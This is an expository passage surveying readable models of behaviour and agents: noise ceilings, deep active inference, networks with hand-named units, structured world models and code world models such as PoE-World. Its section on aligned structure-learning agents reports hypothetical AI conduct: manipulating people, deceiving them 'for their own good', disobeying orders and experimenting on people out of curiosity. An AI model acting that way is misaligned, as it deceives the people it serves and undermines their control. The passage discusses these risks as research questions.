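
### Finding where a readable theory fails

A noise ceiling is more useful when researchers calculate it for each choice separately. Suppose a network gave a probability of 0.9 to the choice someone made, and a readable model gave it 0.3. The readable model scored 1.1 nats worse than the network on that choice, so it may be missing something that matters in this situation. If both gave 0.5, the comparison is uninformative. Researchers can sort choices by this difference to find where the readable model fails.

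Mayank Agrawal and colleagues proposed this method in 2020 and called it scientific regret minimisation. Oh and Gobet say that Kuperwajs and colleagues later applied it to a board game similar to noughts and crosses, using 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players. With their network, Kuperwajs and colleagues found systematic failures in a readable model of how people plan that the raw moves had not revealed. Oh and Gobet argue that their own small models could do the same for many experiments, but they don't report improving a theory this way.

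The designs can be compared by how much of the model a person can still read.

| Design | What keeps a name | What becomes opaque | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-ANN | the option values, and the separate effects of rewards and past actions | the update rules and the memory | all of the measured gap, in one task |
| Very small networks | nothing until researchers interpret the plots | the weights | as accurate as larger networks in the animal tasks; people needed 5 to 20 units |
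| t-RNN | the theory's parameters, at every choice | how the network estimates them and predicts the next choice | part of the gap in one dataset, with no clear gap left in the other |
| Centaur and its successors | nothing | the whole model | used to estimate the ceiling |
| Classical model with a rule found by a network | everything | nothing | nearly all, for the monkey data |

The last design is the most attractive for someone who wants meaningful parameters, because the network is no longer needed once it has helped to build the model. It worked in the monkey task because the missing rule was simple. In the human tasks, Ji-An and colleagues also improved classical models by adding rules they had found with their networks.

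Language models may be able to do some of this work. Oh and Gobet report that a system called GeCCo uses a language model to write readable models of behaviour as computer code, and that these models matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handcrafted ones. But a new rule that improves prediction can still have the wrong name, as happened with perseverance. Psych-101 is of little use for checking this because each participant took part in only one experiment, so researchers can't test whether a person's parameter keeps its value in another task.

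## Can these agents handle richer worlds without losing readable parameters?

The hybrids that predict people's choices deal with a few options and rewards. An agent that acts on camera images or runs a factory deals with a world too large to describe in tables. The observation block A must contain a probability for every possible observation in every state, and there are about 10¹²³³ possible black-and-white images of 64 × 64 pixels.

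Researchers have tried replacing the tables with neural networks, larger models built from simple standard parts, or programs that a language model writes. These replacements differ in how much of the model a person can still read, edit and check as it grows.

### Neural networks in place of the tables

In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods* (2020), Fountas, Mediano and colleagues built an agent that uses four neural networks in place of the two-lever agent's tables and formulas.

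| Network | What it does | Counterpart in the two-lever agent |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | predicts a picture from the hidden state | observation block A |
| Transition | predicts the next hidden state from the current one and an action | transition block B |
| Encoder | estimates the hidden state from a picture | updating the belief by Bayes' rule |
| Habit | proposes an action without planning | none (the prior E in larger models) |

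The hidden state is a list of ten numbers. The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. The habit network guides which actions the search tries first.

In one of the two test tasks, the agent moves a shape around a picture and earns a reward when the shape crosses the bottom edge. The reward depends on the shape and where it crosses. Fountas and colleagues compared several active inference agents with one that only maximised reward. They all earned similar rewards, but the active inference agents explored more and predicted rewards more accurately.

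The preferences in this agent are still readable, because the designers set the log-preference for each outcome equal to its reward. A plan's score also splits into expected reward, information about the hidden state, and information about the networks' own weights. But the ten numbers have no labels, so someone has to work out which number tracks which property, as researchers did with the channels of the Sokoban agents. Fountas and colleagues report that the agent learns to keep independent properties of the scene in separate numbers, which would make this easier.

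More recently, Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta (2025), in *Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments*, applied this design to a simulated part of a car factory, where the agent switches identical machines on and off to save energy without losing much production. The agent measures its success over the past eight hours, which can include thousands of actions, so looking a few steps ahead gives it almost no useful information.

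Its transition network therefore predicts the hidden state 300 steps ahead in a single calculation. That state depends on how the agent behaves in the meantime, so the transition network also receives a summary of the actor, the network that chooses actions. Training alternates between making these predictions more accurate and adjusting the actor's weights to lower the expected free energy of the predicted future.

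The comparison was with deep Q-networks from an earlier study, each trained with a different setting of the reward.

| Agent (reward setting) | Production lost | Energy saved | Energy saved per part produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (0.93) | 4.8% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Deep Q-network (0.94) | 3.3% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Active inference | 2.6% | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Deep Q-network (0.97) | 1.2% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
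| Deep Q-network (0.99) | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

(The last column follows from the other two. Three more settings, not shown, gave results in the same range.)

The active inference agent saved the most energy per part, but five of the seven deep Q-networks lost less production. Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues ran the final one-month test on the best-performing instance from their evaluations, which may slightly overstate the agent's performance. They built a preference score from energy use and production and included it in what the agent observes. They call this score analogous to a reward function, though they also present the agent as working without a handcrafted reward.

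A manager could read that score and change it. The decoder's predictions of machine states and stock levels are also readable, and anyone can check them against what happens 300 steps later. But nothing in the model explains why the actor switched off a particular machine at a particular moment.

Edits also take effect more slowly than in the two-lever agent, where a new value of c changes the next choice. This agent's policy is stored in the actor's weights, so a new preference would affect behaviour only as further training adjusted them. In a larger factory, the agent's preference score might stay as short as before, but its networks would probably have to grow.

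### An agent that only moved down

Adding neural networks to active inference can also change what its terms do. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) built such an agent one network at a time and tested each version in the same kind of shape-moving environment. They tried five definitions of expected free energy and three ways of choosing actions, but only the versions that maximised reward solved the task.

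They then compared two agents that differed only in whether the score included an information term. They measured how similar the agents' networks were with centred kernel alignment, which checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in a layer of one network also do so in the other. Most layers were very similar. The exceptions were the last layer of the network that scores actions and the layers that output the uncertainty of the encoder and the transition network.

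If most of the layers represent the world in the same way in both agents, those layers are as hard to read in the active inference agent as in the reward-maximising one. Active inference would then do little to make a neural network readable.

The uncertainty layers did help Champion and colleagues find the fault. In the agent with the information term, the transition network made confident predictions only for the action "down". The researchers infer that the agent always chose "down" and so collected too little data about the other actions.

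The information term in this agent measured the mismatch between the state that the transition network predicted and the state that the encoder inferred from the next picture. The agent preferred actions with a small mismatch. Suppose both networks output bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If their averages differ by 1 for "left" and by 0.1 for "down", the mismatch is 0.5 nats for "left" and 0.005 for "down". The agent therefore moves down, trains on the result, and predicts the effect of "down" more accurately next time. Moving down also had an average reward of zero, while the other actions had negative averages, so the reward did not discourage this behavior.

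This is the reverse of curiosity, since the two-lever agent scores an action higher when it expects the result to change its belief. The name "information gain" therefore doesn't show how a deep agent will behave, and even the term's sign needs checking, as it did in the papers on AXIOM and BRAIN. Fountas and colleagues found that their information-seeking agents collected as much reward as the others, so the failure isn't inevitable. Their agent planned by tree search and calculated the terms differently. Champion and colleagues conclude that the right form of the information term for deep agents is still unsettled.

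### Networks whose units have names

Designers could also label a network's units before training it. In *Self Reward Design with Fine-grained Interpretability*, Tjoa and Guan (2021) set the weights of small networks by hand so that every unit had a stated purpose, and then trained the networks.

Their simplest example is a robot fish that can eat or move and that sees three squares, each containing 0.5 if there is food and 0 if there isn't. One unit, "food here", subtracts 0.5 from the value of the fish's own square to get x, and then computes

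activation = ε / (x² + ε),

where ε is a small number. With food on the square, x is 0 and the activation is 1. Without food, x is −0.5, and for ε = 0.01 the activation is only 0.04. Another unit detects food further ahead, and a third holds the fish's energy. The connections from these units to "eat" and "move" express rules such as "eat when hungry and there is food".

A second group of named units computes whether each action was right. For example, eating is right when the fish is hungry and has food. Training adds up the results for "right" and "wrong" over eight steps, then adjusts the weights to strengthen whichever has the larger total. The fish survived without training, and after 12,000 rounds it ate whenever it could and had more energy on average. But because the network supplies its own training target, training could also reinforce the designer's mistakes about which actions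 are right.

Tjoa and Guan also built a network with 180 parameters that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. It succeeded about 90% of the time, even with 10% randomness in its actions, and its design made it avoid lava, which was absent from its training. Another of their networks made a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run forwards without training. They did not compare their networks with deep RL, which they expected to perform very well on some of these problems.

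Before training, a person can read and change every weight in these networks. After training, the labels are less certain, because different final weights can perform equally well and Tjoa and Guan know of no way to keep the weights in readable patterns during training. They also acknowledge that such networks would be hard to design for problems with high-dimensional inputs, such as computer vision. To name every unit of a network that processes camera images, a person would first have to know how to solve the problem.

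### Standard parts for larger models

Designers can specify only the form of a model's parts and let the agent learn the parameter values, instead of setting every value by hand. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, by Lancelot Da Costa and three colleagues, proposes two such parts.

For categorical variables, the part is a hidden Markov model, which becomes a POMDP like the two-lever agent's when actions are added. For continuous variables, the part is a switching linear dynamical system, in which a switch selects one of several linear rules, as in AXIOM's library of motions. In the "recurrent" version, an object's position affects the switch, so a ball rolling across a pool table starts to follow the bounce rule when it reaches a cushion.

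The continuous part is needed because tables grow too fast. Describing an object moving through a room takes three numbers for position and three for velocity. If a designer divides each into ten levels, there are a million states, and the transition table for a single action has 10¹² entries. A linear rule for the same six numbers has only 42 parameters, not counting those for random variation, and a person can read that many, especially when most are 0 or 1.

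Learning which parts a model needs is called structure learning. The number of possible structures is enormous, with more than 10¹² ways of arranging cause-and-effect links among just ten variables. Da Costa and his colleagues would fix most of the structure and search over four kinds of depth:

- Temporal depth is how many time steps the model covers.
- Hierarchical depth is how many levels it has, from abstract plans down to detailed movements.
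- Factorial depth is how many properties change independently. Three properties with ten values each need a table of a million entries if the model combines them, but only 300 entries if it treats them separately.
- Generalised depth is how much the model remembers about motion, such as velocity and acceleration.

Besides AXIOM, the paper's evidence includes video and jazz generated without neural networks. In the robotics and behavioural studies it cites, people wrote the models' structure by hand. Da Costa and his colleagues say the main unsolved problem is learning structure and parameters together at scale. Current methods add structure piece by piece as data arrive, the way AXIOM adds clusters, and they work only for fairly small models.

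The paper describes these models as already interpretable because they are sparse and hierarchical, but it cites no test of this with people. Each part keeps a readable form as the model grows, and an engineer could correct the rule for a bounce without changing the rule for rolling. But when a learning algorithm creates the states, someone still has to work out what those states represent.

Checking has a further limit, because these models represent uncertainty about states and parameters but not yet about structure. For example, a model can represent uncertainty about where the ball is and how fast it slows down, but not about whether the model is missing something, such as a magnet under the table.

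### Would readable structure make agents safer?

Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) argue in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* that agents that learn the structure of their world might also be easier to align with human values and intentions. People are part of that world, so such an agent could also learn the models people use to understand the world. In active inference, a person's model includes their preferences, so the agent could learn what people want and act to bring it about. If the agent used interpretable parts, people could also read its understanding of the world and see why it acts as it does.

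They define harm to a person as how surprising that person's experiences are under their own model, measured as −log P(experience). An agent could then plan as usual, with low harm to people as its preferred outcome. They use this definition to sketch a mathematical version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to injure people or let them come to harm.

The first step assumes that agents can represent others with different generative models, but Da Costa and colleagues say that such agents still have to be developed. They also note that no matter how much data an agent has, several structures may explain it equally well, and suggest that the agent keep several candidates with a probability for each. This would prevent false confidence, but it wouldn't tell the agent which candidate is right. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even complete knowledge of a person's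 behaviour doesn't reveal the person's preferences without assumptions about how the person plans.

The definition of harm also depends on treating expectations as preferences. Suppose a commuter expects the train to be late nine days out of ten. A late train has a surprise of 0.11 nats and a punctual one has 2.30, so a punctual train would count as the greater harm. Supporters can reply that in active inference the model describes how things should ideally go, so the commuter's model gives punctual trains a high probability. But then the agent has to separate what the commuter wants from what the commuter expects, and confusion between the two is what makes fitting so difficult.

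Da Costa and colleagues expect such agents to be cautious, because minimising expected free energy favours actions that avoid bad outcomes and reduce uncertainty, such as asking people what they mean. But an agent can also reduce its uncertainty in harmful ways. AXIOM kept crashing into things early in a game because collisions were informative, and an agent curious about people might experiment on them. Its preferences against doing so would have to be strong enough to outweigh the information it would gain.

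An agent that understands people won't necessarily be kind to them either. Da Costa and colleagues point out that a hostile agent could use a good model of people to manipulate them, and that a benevolent one might deceive people for their own good or disobey their orders. They suggest limiting what such agents can do until the agents understand well enough what benefits people.

Finally, the model has to stay readable at the size the task requires. Da Costa and colleagues want models that can describe any natural environment but are simple enough to learn, and acknowledge a tension between these aims. Using neural networks for the complicated parts would help the models describe more environments, but the researchers expect it to make the models harder to interpret.

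The most plausible and most modest part of the argument is that an inspector who can read an agent's world model can search it for dangerous beliefs or goals before anyone switches the agent on. This requires a readable model of a realistic environment, but the agent doesn't need to understand people. The building-blocks paper, published a year later, still lists demonstrations of safety as future work.

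### World models written as programs

A computer program can describe a complicated world in a form people already know how to read. WorldCoder, which Hao Tang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to write such a program. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes Python code that predicts the next state and the reward, and revises it until its output is correct. For example, if the program predicts that a player will walk through a wall, but the records show that the player stayed put, the language model has to add a rule about walls. A planner then uses the finished program to choose actions.

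*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024) uses a similar loop, with a tree search to guide the writing and debugging of code. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, reports that WorldCoder needs relatively little experience and can move to a new environment by editing its code. But *CASSANDRA* (2026) points out that WorldCoder assumes nothing happens by chance and keeps its whole world model in a single program.

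Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the program into hundreds of small ones, called experts. One expert might contain the rule "if the player touches a skull, the player dies", and another "if the player is on a platform and the action is left, the horizontal velocity is −2". The model's prediction is a weighted product:

P(next observation) ∝ P₁^θ₁ × P₂^θ₂ × …

Here P₁ is the probability that the first expert gives to an observation, and θ₁ is that expert's weight. Suppose the player's velocity can only be −2 or 0. One expert with a weight of 1 gives −2 a probability of 0.9, and another with a weight of 0.5 gives it 0.2. The product is 0.9 × 0.2^0.5 = 0.40 for −2 and 0.1 × 0.8^0.5 = 0.09 for 0. Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives −2 a combined probability of 0.82. If the second expert's weight were 0, the probability would be 0.9. An expert whose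 rule doesn't apply gives every value the same probability, so it has no effect.

Whenever the agent has collected more experience, a language model proposes experts from short stretches of recorded play. A standard optimiser then sets the experts' weights to best predict the records, and the system deletes experts with very low weights.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross ladders and platforms to reach a key before scoring any points. They also made a variant of each game with new arrangements of the same kinds of objects. The main deep RL baseline was PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm.

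| Agent | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions directly | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO after 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO after 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

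(A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21.)

PoE-World and WorldCoder were given a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames from each original game, then took at most 3,000 steps of their own. With so little experience, PoE-World did best in all four games and was the only agent that ever reached the key. It still lost badly at Pong, where PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it but eventually won easily.

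PoE-World also had help that PPO did not. Its demonstrations showed how the games work, though none reached the key, and its language model's training data may have included text about both games. It learns from a list of objects that a separate detector supplies, not from pixels. The researchers had to repair this detector by hand for each game, so they couldn't run the full set of Atari games. PoE-World's lead, like AXIOM's, may come partly from starting with a world already divided into objects.

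The scores of 100 also don't reflect some failures. In a separate count, the planner succeeded in five of nine attempts at Montezuma's Revenge and four of nine at the variant. Without learned constraints that rule out physically impossible scenes, it succeeded in only two of nine at each. Yet in the original game, removing the constraints only reduced how often the model predicted the next observation correctly from 31% to 30%. A program's accuracy on single steps can therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will plan with it.

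Code world models can also speed up deep RL. Piriyakulkij and colleagues found that PPO pretrained in PoE-World's simulation needed 200,000 steps in the real game to beat random play, compared with a million without pretraining. The policy is still a neural network, so the readable model would help explain what the policy trained on but not why it chooses an action.

### What happens as the programs grow

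WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge has fewer than 100 lines. A programmer could read it in a few minutes and see that it lets the player fly around the map and fire bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World's model gets the ladders and platforms right, but it has more than 4,000 lines.

Each expert in PoE-World is still short enough to read, and a person can delete or correct it without rewriting the others. But to predict what the whole model will do, the reader has to find every expert that applies and combine their predictions using the weights. The experts also use the full history of observations instead of a shared hidden state, because adding a new hidden variable would mean updating all of them. This keeps the experts independent, but it means that PoE-World, unlike the two-lever agent, has no current belief that a reader can look up.

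The clearest advantage of programs is that they are easier to check. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), people can inspect, replay and verify the code independently of the language model that wrote it. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a small planning task. An agent that planned with a verified program scored 7.5, the same as one that planned with the true environment, while an agent acting at random scored 3.8. When a language model predicted each next state directly, the planner scored 0 and took 86 seconds per episode instead of 0.03. Some of those failures occurred because the software couldn't parse the language model's replies, so the score doesn't show how often the model's predictions were wrong.

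Writing the program for a simple game is cheap. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) had a language model write Connect Four as a program, and refined the program until it predicted every tested move correctly. A planner using the program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model playing directly, and the paper's experiments cost about two dollars in total. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that repeatedly writing, revising and running larger models can be expensive.

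Passing every test doesn't prove that a program is right, because the tests may never reach a rare rule. If a rule matters in one move out of 1,000, a test on 500 randomly chosen moves will miss it 61% of the time. A planner can make this worse by steering into untested situations where the faulty program predicts a reward. A person can check the code for a board game against the published rules, but nobody has a complete list of rules for a factory or a road.

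Recent systems try to extend programs to more complex worlds. CASSANDRA uses a language model to suggest causal relationships in environments where chance plays a large part. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent controls the state of a visual world through a program, and a neural network renders that state as realistic video. A person can read and edit where the program places things, but can only judge the video by watching it.

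Other researchers have language models write the agent's policy as a program, without a separate world model. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) examines how well these programs perform and how much interaction they need. The programs are readable in the same way as the decision trees copied from deep RL agents, and have the same drawback when the world changes.
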